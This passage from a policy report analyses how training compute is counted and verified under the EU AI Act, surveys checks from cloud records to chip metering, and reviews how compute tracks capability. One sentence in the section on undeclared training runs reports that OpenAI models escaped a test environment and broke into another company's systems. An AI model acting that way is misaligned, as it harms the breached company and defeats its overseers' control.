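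This imprecision is tolerable in the EU, where a cautious provider near the threshold can notify anyway and contest the presumption. A treaty that prohibited runs above a fixed amount of compute would need a much more exact rule, or a safety margin below the prohibited level.

Estimates are far less certain when a developer discloses little. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives each entry in its database one of three confidence grades, with a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time: within a factor of 3 for "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, which relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time, is speculative. A speculative estimate of 2 × 10^25 would range from about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26, which includes both the EU and the American thresholds. For some models with even less information, Epoch AI estimates compute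 from benchmark scores, using the usual relationship between the two. It advises excluding these estimates from studies of how compute relates to benchmark performance, since they already assume that relationship.

### What belongs in the total

The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training. The Act's preamble is the main guide to what that word covers. Recital 111 includes compute used before deployment for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

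Under a test based only on intention, a company might argue that the computation used to train its model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't count because its purpose was safety. Erben and colleagues advise against such an exemption because safety training can also make a model more capable, and the two purposes are hard to separate. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should include all computation that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters, whatever its purpose. They should generally also count any other computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.

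The guidelines apply this broad definition only to the 10^25 threshold. The 10^23 criterion includes only the computation that contributes directly to parameter changes, so the same model can have two different official amounts of training compute.

Erben and colleagues propose a more mechanical test. Under this test, a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state and so would be of little use for training another model.

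Whether to count computation beyond the parameter updates matters most for reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, because the system searched through many possible continuations. Training on that move took only about 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the parameter updates would therefore miss more than 99% of the computation. The moves were also tailored to the system's ability at that point in training, so the search belongs in the total.

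Reinforcement learning for language models works on the same principle, usually with a less extreme ratio. The model needs about 2N operations to generate each token and 6N to train on it. If it writes ten answers of equal length and trains on only one, generation takes 20N operations for every 6N of training. A developer who applied the 6ND formula to the training tokens alone would leave out about three-quarters of the operations. Erben and colleagues concede that they have little insight into how companies train reasoning models this way, which makes it hard to give definitive guidance.

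Both the Commission's guidelines and the study's proposals exclude failed and exploratory experiments from the total. Erben and colleagues argue that such experiments add to the developer's general knowledge, much as published research does, but leave nothing in the final model's parameters. Epoch AI also excludes trial runs, partly because developers seldom report them. Excluding experiments ties the figure to one model, but it means that training compute can greatly understate the compute a company used to develop that model. Two companies could report the same total even if one ran hundreds of experiments to find a design that the other copied.

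### Small items and the Tülu case

Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed accounting for operations that together take less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asked about them. They chose 20% because averaging the two estimation methods already leaves an error of about 18%, and they saw little point in recording items smaller than the error.

This is sensible for a model far from the threshold, but it could determine whether a model close to the threshold falls above or below it. If a developer counts 9 × 10^24 FLOP and leaves out items that make up 19% of the total, the true figure is 1.1 × 10^25. The omitted share could also include important training, such as the post-training of DeepSeek-R1, which was an estimated 20% of the total. The study also calls for a hardware estimate, which partly guards against this because it would normally include the small items.

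Tülu 405B shows how small an item can be. The Allen Institute for AI built it from Llama 3.1 405B and published its training recipe. One stage was preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The developers collected several models' answers to a set of prompts, had another capable model score them, and paired better answers with worse ones. They then trained Tülu to make the better answers more likely, using a frozen copy from before this stage as a reference.

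The study's test excludes the compute used to produce the prompts, answers and scores, because other developers could reuse them. It includes the calculations with the frozen copy, because their results are useful only for this model. Those calculations take 2 operations per parameter per token, and training takes the usual 6. For 150 million tokens and 405 billion parameters, the total is 8 × (1.5 × 10^8) × (4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP. Training the original model took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 80,000 times as much.

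Preference tuning raised Tülu's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues call this marginal, but they warn that such methods can greatly improve particular capabilities with very little compute, including capabilities that matter for systemic risk. They suggest that a regulator could then demand that developers count the stage despite its small size. However, adding 5 × 10^20 to 4 × 10^25 would not change the reported figure, so the regulator would benefit only from the technical details submitted with it.

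The institute would also not be responsible for Meta's original training run under the EU rules. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

### Combined models and the lack of a standard

The European Commission's guidelines and the study by Erben and colleagues differ most on models that developers build by combining others. Suppose a company trains ten models separately with 10^25 FLOP each and joins them into one mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, or 10^25 FLOP, while the guidelines include the compute used to train all the combined parameters, or 10^26 FLOP.

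Erben and colleagues argue that combining models mostly pools abilities they already have, so adding up their compute would overstate the combined model's capability. They recognise that a company could use their rule to hide compute, but they know of no evidence that anyone does. Under their rule, a combination of ten models of 8 × 10^24 FLOP each would stay below the EU threshold, while the guidelines would put it at 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines' approach seems safer, because a provider whose model is above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption, while a provider need not report a model below it.

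The two approaches are closer for other kinds of merging. When a developer averages several versions of a model saved during one training run, Erben and colleagues count the run once. When a developer merges several specialised models built from the same base model, Erben and colleagues count the base model's compute once and add the compute used for each specialisation.

| Question | European Commission guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
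|---|---|---|
| Estimation method | Any, if the provider judges it accurate to within 30% | Both methods, averaged |
| Failed experiments | Left out | Left out |
| Generating synthetic data | Counted unless the data are public | Left out if other developers could reuse the data |
| Training a separate model to score answers | Left out | Left out unless the two models train together |
| Joining separately trained models into a mixture of experts | Compute for all the combined parameters | Compute for the largest component |
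| Minor items | No general exemption | No detailed tracking if they total less than 20% |

The Commission warns that its list of exclusions may change as technology changes. Erben and colleagues started from measurement guidance published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and found no standard method that works across different model designs and ways of training. A reported figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the compute was estimated and which stages were included. Comparing two companies' figures requires knowing this for both.

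## Can an outside body check the figure, and what does checking cost?

If the developer hands over its records, one official can judge in about three weeks whether a declared compute figure is plausible. Finding an undeclared training run takes much more work, and near the EU threshold it may be impossible without an informant. Erben and colleagues treat the two tasks separately because understating the compute of a known model is a different offence from never reporting the model.

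Regulators have barely started checking compute figures themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that they still rely on developers' own figures. The UK, one of the three jurisdictions it surveyed, has no compute threshold and tests models by agreement with their developers. Since August, the European Commission has been able to compel providers to answer its questions, which at least makes reporting a false figure riskier.

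### Checking a declared figure

The check starts with what the provider sends. A notification under Article 52 must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, and Erben and colleagues suggest that providers send it when they commit their chips to pre-training, between a few days and two weeks before the run starts. By then the provider has finished its small trial runs and can supply:

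- the number and type of chips for each phase of training
- the utilisation it expects, based on the trials
- the number format and the assumptions behind its estimate
- the shortest and longest times that the run might take

Meta published most of this for Llama 3, but not full details of the training data. A developer that keeps training one model indefinitely never commits at a single moment, so Erben and colleagues suggest that it give notice when it commits to a training plan that will pass the threshold within a set period.

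An official can use these inputs to repeat both calculations from the previous section in an afternoon. Erben and colleagues would treat a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. That test is very loose, because tenfold is also the gap between the EU and Californian thresholds. A threefold mismatch seems worth asking about, given that the two methods differed by a factor of only about 1.4 on average.

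The official can make a third estimate from electricity use, because the Act requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. A facility with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. At 40% utilisation, those chips perform 10^25 operations in 29 days and use about 7 gigawatt-hours. If a provider declared 8 × 10^24 FLOP but recorded 20 gigawatt-hours for the run, it would have to explain why it used more than three times the expected energy. The official also needs to know the type of chip, because the conversion depends on it.

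All three estimates use the provider's own data. If they agree, the provider's account is consistent, but Erben and colleagues accept that such comparisons cannot rule out fraud.

The European Commission's legal powers partly make up for this. *Article 91* lets it ask a provider for its documentation and any additional information needed to assess compliance, and a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows five years to impose the fine, counted from the end of the offence if it is continuing. A provider can therefore still be fined for a false figure long after the training run, when staff who have moved to other companies may be more willing to talk.

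If the documents leave doubts, the European Commission can evaluate the model directly. Its regulation lets it demand the model's weights (its trained parameters), the source code, access to the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters and so verify one of the two inputs to the 6ND formula. Nobody can determine the other input, the number of training tokens, by inspecting a finished model, so the Commission would still need the training logs. The regulation mentions only the computers that host the model, and the cluster that trained it may be somewhere else and busy with other work.

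### What cloud companies could confirm

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, whose records are more independent than the developers' own. These companies already record each customer's hardware, chip-hours, network layout and power draw for billing and fraud detection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the use of such records as deployable today.

Cloud records give an upper limit on the size of a run. A developer that rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days can perform about 2 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation. If it declares a model of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, it may have used the rest for experiments or for serving customers, and a regulator cannot tell from the bill alone. If it rented them for only 20 days, it could have performed no more than about 7 × 10^24 operations at the same utilisation. A regulator can therefore use cloud records more easily to confirm that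 a developer stayed below a threshold than to prove that it crossed one, and can confirm this only if it knows about every cluster the developer used.

A cloud company could narrow this down by using software to separate training from other work, based on patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. Researchers have built classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Even a classifier that accurate produces many false alarms when training is rare. Suppose ten of a company's 1,000 large jobs are training runs and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about fifty other jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who try to disguise their work.

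The legal obstacle is larger than the technical one. Article 91 gives the Commission power over a model's provider but not over the company that rented out the chips. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so a new power over cloud companies would have limited reach without help from other governments. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for the records and submit them as proof. The Commission could presumably also require providers to hand over invoices they already have. Neither route would make the check much more independent for a company such as Google, which trains models in its own data centres.

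### When a model performs too well for its stated compute

A regulator can check the figure without any records by estimating compute from the model's test scores. Scaling laws predict performance from compute, and the regulator can apply them in reverse. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models that providers have declared to be well below the threshold.

A surprisingly high score is a good reason to investigate a provider but a poor basis for a fine, because it doesn't show whether the provider understated its compute, trained the model more efficiently or used a stronger model's outputs. In the EU, all of these possibilities deserve attention, because the Commission can designate a model that matches the most advanced ones whatever its compute.

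### Finding a run that nobody declared

The AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, so even if a provider doesn't report a model, the AI Office can see that it is on sale and ask how much compute the provider used. Mätzler infers from the office's first formal requests that the office expects providers to have already checked their models against the criteria for systemic risk. Christoph (2026) writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that companies that stay outside the code of practice can expect more requests and more detailed ones. Meta is the most prominent of these companies.

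A check that starts from models on the market misses any model that a company trains and keeps for itself, though the Act regulates models less before release anyway. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the Act generally exempts testing before release, which left enforcement unclear when OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and broke into another company's systems.

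A regulator that wants to find training runs before any product appears has to look for the chips. One proposal would have cloud companies record who rents large amounts of compute, who owns the customer and what the compute is for. It is modeled on the money-laundering rules that require banks to identify their customers. President Biden's order, while in force, required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a version by Egan and Heim in which cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

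At 40% utilisation, 10^25 operations take about 7 million H100-hours, so a warning at half the threshold would come at 3.5 million. Any one company can easily do this arithmetic, but it sees only its own customers. A complete picture would require companies in several countries to share what they know, which the AI Act does not oblige them to do.

### Registers and satellites

Regulators could also keep a register of large clusters and ask the owners what they train. Some of this information is public. Meta, for example, announced that it was buying 350,000 H100s. The American order required companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at full speed. At 40% utilisation, a training run on such a cluster would pass the EU threshold in less than three days.

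Large training runs last up to about four months, which is long enough for about 2,500 H100s to perform 10^25 operations, the EU threshold. A register meant to cover every run above that threshold would have to include clusters about one-fortieth the size of the smallest ones the American register covered.

Satellite detection becomes unreliable at the same scale. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100s or equivalent, because such a facility needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers that are unusual for a building of its size. A facility a tenth that size uses the same air-cooled units as a hospital or hotel. In the test they cite, image-recognition software found every facility above 10 megawatts and none below.

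A cluster of 2,500 H100s draws about 2.5 megawatts, so satellites would probably not detect it. A run of 10^26 operations in four months needs about 24,000 H100s, a cluster large enough to find. Physical detection therefore works much better for California's threshold than for the EU's, and newer chips will make the facilities smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis, and that a determined owner might hide even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

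### People who know

Staff can reveal the size of a large training run, which satellites can't see. Many people know it roughly, including the engineers who ran it and the finance department that paid for the chips. Article 87 of the Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations, and the Commission has opened a confidential reporting tool. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations.

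A single well-documented report could expose a false figure or a missing model at almost no cost to the regulator. But the regulator can't count on getting such reports, and the absence of one proves little. Smaller facilities also employ fewer people who could make one, so reports, like satellite images, are less useful for checking them.

| Method | Information it needs | Who holds it | EU access in December 2026 | How sure the result is |
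|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the provider's estimates | Parameters, tokens, chips, time, utilisation, energy | Provider | Yes, under Article 91 | Within about a factor of two, if the inputs are true |
| Inspecting the model | Weights and code | Provider | Yes, as part of an evaluation | Exact for parameters, weak for tokens |
| Cloud records | Chip-hours and network layout | Cloud company, with invoices at the provider | Only through the provider | An upper limit for each known cluster |
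| Test scores | Results on standard tests | Anyone who can use the model | Yes | Good enough to prompt questions |
| Customer identification | Identities and accumulated chip-hours | Cloud companies | No | Good for one company's customers |
| Cluster register | Size, location and owner | Owners and chip sellers | No duty to report under the AI Act | Good for very large clusters, poor for small ones |
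| Whistleblowers | Inside knowledge | Staff | Yes, through a confidential tool | Potentially decisive, but unpredictable |

### What outsiders can estimate without cooperation

Epoch AI's estimates for models with undisclosed training compute show how much a regulator could learn without developers' cooperation. The 90% ranges on these estimates run from a factor of 3 for the best-documented models to a factor of 31 for the most speculative.

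An outside estimate can settle whether a model exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if its whole range lies on one side of that threshold. Given these ranges, the central estimate must be at least 3 × 10^25 in the best case, and about 3 × 10^26 in the most speculative, for the whole range to lie above. It must be under about 3 × 10^24 or 3 × 10^23 respectively for the whole range to lie below. Outsiders can therefore say with some confidence that the very largest undisclosed models are above the threshold. They can say much less about models within a factor of ten of it, whose classification is most likely to be disputed. The AI Office could reasonably use such estimates to choose whom to question, but it would need better evidence to impose a fine.

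Outsiders know more about who owns the chips than about where they are housed. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. It identified the facilities housing just 15% of the total, though it looked only for large facilities.

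A regulator that knows who owns the chips knows whom to ask, which may be enough in most cases, but it still can't tell what the chips did. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining chips and leave about a million unaccounted for. If those chips were comparable to H100s, 0.25% of them could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in four months. Chip counts would have to be far more complete to rule out an undeclared run of that size.

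### Chips that keep signed records

The most ambitious proposals would have the chips themselves report how much work they had done. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe several such mechanisms, drawing on a 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. A basic version of this compute accounting would work as follows:

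1. A meter on each chip counts operations, and the running total can only go up.
2. At intervals the chip reports its total and signs the report with a secret digital key stored inside it.
3. The regulator checks the signature with a matching public key, which shows that the report came from that chip and that nobody has altered it.
4. The regulator adds up the totals for all the chips in the cluster.

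The regulator would learn how much computation took place without seeing the model or its training data. It could use measured utilisation in the hardware formula instead of a guess, and would no longer depend on the provider's account.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs. One spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that falls as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of the transistors on an H100, but each block is physically exposed. Another design uses a separate processor in a sealed case, which monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. This design is easier to protect, but a single successful attack would defeat it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

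The cheapest design reuses counters that H100s already contain. Engineers built them for debugging, and software on the chip can access them, so this design offers the least protection against tampering. The paper nevertheless describes it as suitable for domestic regulation where companies cooperate. That fairly describes the EU's situation, since it deals mostly with large companies that have customers and revenue to lose. A treaty between rival states would need much stronger protection.

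Even a perfect meter would count everything the chips did, including failed experiments, the serving of finished models and the repeated calculations that the EU lets providers leave out, so someone would still have to connect the total to a particular model. Three of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would do this by rerunning part of the declared work. In one method, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. An inspector starts from one copy, repeats a short stretch of training on the recorded data and checks whether the result matches the next copy. Repeating 1% of a 10^25 FLOP run, estimated earlier at $12.5 million, would cost about $125,000 in chip time.

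Chip-based metering is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* places it in the third of four readiness grades, for plausible ideas without working prototypes. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the technology, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the work began at the end of 2026, regulators could start relying on metering sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. O'Gara and colleagues also point to unsolved problems with tampering, privacy, cost, and the variety of chips and networks that developers use.

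### What checking costs

Defenders of compute thresholds say that compute takes little work to verify, and a rough estimate supports them for declared figures. An official might spend three working days reading a notification and repeating the calculations, five requesting and studying missing information, four comparing the answers with energy use, invoices and test scores, and three on legal review, for a total of 15 days per model.

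Erben and colleagues recommend thresholds that pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Twenty checks a year would take 300 working days, or about 1.4 full-time staff at 220 days each. Fifty checks a year would need fewer than four people. If providers disputed every check and each took four times as long, twenty checks a year would need five or six people.

The AI Office has enough staff for that. Stan put its evaluation unit at 36 people in July, so 1.4 people would be about 4% of the unit. Other counts are similar. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who put the AI safety team at 38 of the office's 145 staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work* quotes a parliamentary reply that put the unit at more than 40, most with technical backgrounds. The same people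 also have to judge providers' safety testing and evaluate models themselves, which takes far more time per model than checking an operation count.

The staff time needed to find undeclared runs depends on where the office starts looking. If it sent a short questionnaire to a hundred providers with models on the EU market and spent a day on each reply, the work would take less than half a person-year, but the office would again be relying on what providers told it.

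An independent search has to start with data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Clusters just large enough for a four-month run of 10^25 FLOP fall between those sizes, so there are probably between 1,325 and 30,000 candidates. Checking each one once, at three days each, would take 18 to 400 person-years, compared with 1.4 for twenty declared models. Most of the data centres would have nothing to do with AI, and inspectors could not identify the ones that did from satellite images. They would have to go inside, mostly in countries where the Commission has no power to enter.

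More staff would help with only part of this. Soares reports that the Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a recommendation by the group Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A team of that size could check every declared figure many times over, but at three days per building it would need about two and a half years to inspect 30,000 facilities once.

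## How closely does training compute track capability, and how fast is the link changing?

A correct count of training operations helps a regulator only as far as it indicates what a model can do. For models that one developer builds with the same methods, compute predicts average performance well but individual skills poorly. It is a worse guide for comparing models from different developers or years. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance has been falling by a factor of roughly two to three each year. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on a hard science test with perhaps a sixth of the training compute.

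### Models of the same period

Training compute predicts a model's loss better than it predicts other measures of performance. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the usual measure of loss, log-perplexity, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next one. Log-perplexity is the average, over every token in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and one that always gave it 25% would score 1.39.

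OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows how regular the relationship can be. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI accurately forecast the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

Such forecasts work within a family of models that share a design, a dataset and a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), but other families follow different curves. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured a scaling exponent of 0.093. This is the α in the formula loss ≈ E + A/C^α, where C is training compute and E is the floor that the loss approaches as compute grows. Another group with the same tokenizer found 0.092 to 0.106, while an earlier study with a different tokenizer and different data found 0.154. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 1,700 times as much compute if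 the exponent is 0.093, and about 90 times as much if it is 0.154. An outsider who knows only the operation count therefore can't calculate the loss, even though the developer can.

The link is looser for benchmark scores. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, Owen (2024) tested how well smaller models' scores forecast those of models with ten times the compute, using eleven kinds of model that spanned five orders of magnitude of compute. The forecasts were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the average score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and by 18 points for individual tasks, which was still better than chance. The EU and Californian thresholds are also a factor of ten apart, so a regulator would face this kind of uncertainty when using models at one threshold to predict how a model at the other would do on a single task.

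Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared about 100 public models. One underlying factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in their benchmark scores. Within each model family, that factor rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² above 0.9. But some families got much more capability than others from the same compute. Training compute is therefore a better guide to capability for a company comparing its own models than for a regulator comparing models from different companies.

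Training compute predicts loss better than it predicts benchmark averages, and benchmark averages better than single skills, partly because each successive measure averages over fewer results. Loss combines a vast number of small predictions, so a model's unusual strengths and weaknesses mostly cancel out. A benchmark average combines perhaps a few thousand questions. Measuring a single skill involves no such averaging, and the skill may need many correct steps in a row, so gradual improvement at each step can look like the sudden arrival of the skill. On a ten-step task, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds 35% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time.

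Skills also depend on what the training data contain. A developer could remove virology papers from the data, or add many worked examples of breaking into computers, and hardly change the operation count. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Neither Owen nor Ruan and colleagues set out to measure dangerous skills, so the idea that compute tracks those skills weakly is an inference from ordinary tasks. The inference seems safe, since the most worrying tasks tend to be long and to rely on specialised knowledge.

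Reinforcement learning has further weakened the link between training compute and capability. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

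The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large if the scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, the top score rose by 14 points in about a year, from 144.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026.

The AI Act's cumulative total includes compute used for reinforcement learning, so it should reflect some of this gain. Whether it reflects enough depends on how much capability each operation adds at that stage, and companies seldom publish the figures needed to tell. Erben and colleagues conclude that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, which they attribute to computation at the time of use, synthetic data and training in which a model learns from its own attempts. They also note that companies now update models so often that it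 is hard to say when one model ends and the next begins, which makes it harder to match an operation count to a test score.

### How fast the required compute falls

Better designs, training methods and data let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known historical estimate of this trend in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, using data on 103 transformers (the design, introduced in 2017, behind nearly all current language models) and 127 other models. They fitted a formula relating each model's loss to its size, the amount of data and the year, and estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

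At that rate, the compute needed after t months is

C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/8)

With a halving time of eight months, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 16 in 32 months, so performance that once took 10^25 FLOP takes about 6 × 10^23. Ho and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The compute needed after 32 months would be about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP with a halving time of five months and 2 × 10^24 with 14 months. Even with 14 months, a developer could match the older model's performance with about a fifth of the original compute.

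The estimate comes from models that other people happened to publish. Larger models and better methods arrived together, so a statistical fit can easily attribute the effects of one to the other. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this could cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten over the whole period.

They took a more direct approach and trained models themselves. They define the gain from a new method as a function f(C). If the old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C / f(C). An f(C) of 2 means the new method needs half the compute. Unlike a single multiplier, a function allows the gain to differ between small and large runs.

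Gundlach and colleagues first changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as how it tracks word order or the procedure for updating its parameters. Most changes reduced the training compute needed by less than a factor of two. The individual savings, including the switch to transformers, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the combined changes saved only a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested still left the total under 100. Ho and colleagues' figures imply a gain of about 22,000 times over the same period.

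Scale explains most of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated both curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, and estimated that switching to early transformers gave a 352-fold efficiency gain. A better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data added a factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at any scale added a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

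On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the two changes that matter more in larger runs. But the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, so the total depends on extrapolating the curves across several orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a small error in the LSTM's exponent could change the total considerably.

Their work also shows that a rate of algorithmic progress is meaningful only relative to a baseline. A series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers, so its growth rate against them is zero.

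Neither study separates out the effect of better training data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is hard to compare between models trained on different data. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year.

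| Work | What it compares | Scale of the training runs | Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10^25 FLOP becomes after 32 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss of published models, 2012–2023 | Whatever developers published | 2.8 times | 6 × 10^23 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss of small models, extended to larger ones, 2012–2023 | Models of at most 29 million parameters; results extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.1 times | 1.4 × 10^24 |
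| Patel and Han | Scores on ten easy benchmarks, 2019–2025 | 10^19 FLOP | 1.9 times | 1.9 × 10^24 |

These works also attribute the gains differently. Ho and colleagues' figure includes anything that improved over time, including data. Gundlach and colleagues credit nearly all of their total to changes in the model and in how developers divide compute. Patel and Han find that data mattered more, but suspect this is less true of large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text. They add that much research on model design made larger runs possible by keeping them from breaking down, and was never meant to save compute.

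For a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, the relevant quantity is f(10^25), with the methods of 2023 as the baseline, but nobody has published it. The experiments stopped far below that scale, and the most important changes they found, the switch to transformers and the better division of compute, were already in use by 2023 and cannot happen again. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suggests how a company could measure something close to it. The company would use the scaling curve of last year's methods to work out how much compute they would have needed to match its new model's performance, then divide that by the compute the new model actually used. In Davidson's invented example, last year's methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP and the new ones took 3 × 10^25, a gain of about three times. Large developers presumably have such figures.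 If they shared them with the AI Office, it could track how fast its threshold was going out of date without relying on experiments at a thousandth of the scale or less.

### OpenAI's loss figures since 2022

The closest thing to public data from the largest developers appeared in November 2026, when Pachocki (2026) released the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that companies should use loss as a common measure for safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training.

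Until February 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Log-perplexity is the natural log of perplexity, so perplexity was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%. At the new rate, log-perplexity falls more in nine months than it did from GPT-3.5 to the beginning of 2026.

The chart shows how good OpenAI's models were at each date, whereas the work on algorithmic efficiency measures how much compute models needed. A fall in loss could come from better algorithms, better data or larger runs, and we can't tell how much each contributed without the compute figure for each model. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would settle much of the question.

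The change of pace suggests a cause other than steady scaling. If a company's methods stay the same and its compute grows by the same factor each year, then under the scaling-law formula, loss falls a little less each year. A sevenfold acceleration must come from a jump in compute, a large improvement in methods or data, or a quirk in the measurement.

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum commenter gw (2026) suggests a fairly mundane explanation for the jump in capability. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, and may then have used the computing capacity it had built up in the meantime. Its president also described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, much of the jump came from a backlog of compute and research, and progress should slow again. The commenter offers this only as a default against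 which to judge other explanations.

The shape of the curve may also be an artefact of how it was measured. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, suspects this. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for that.

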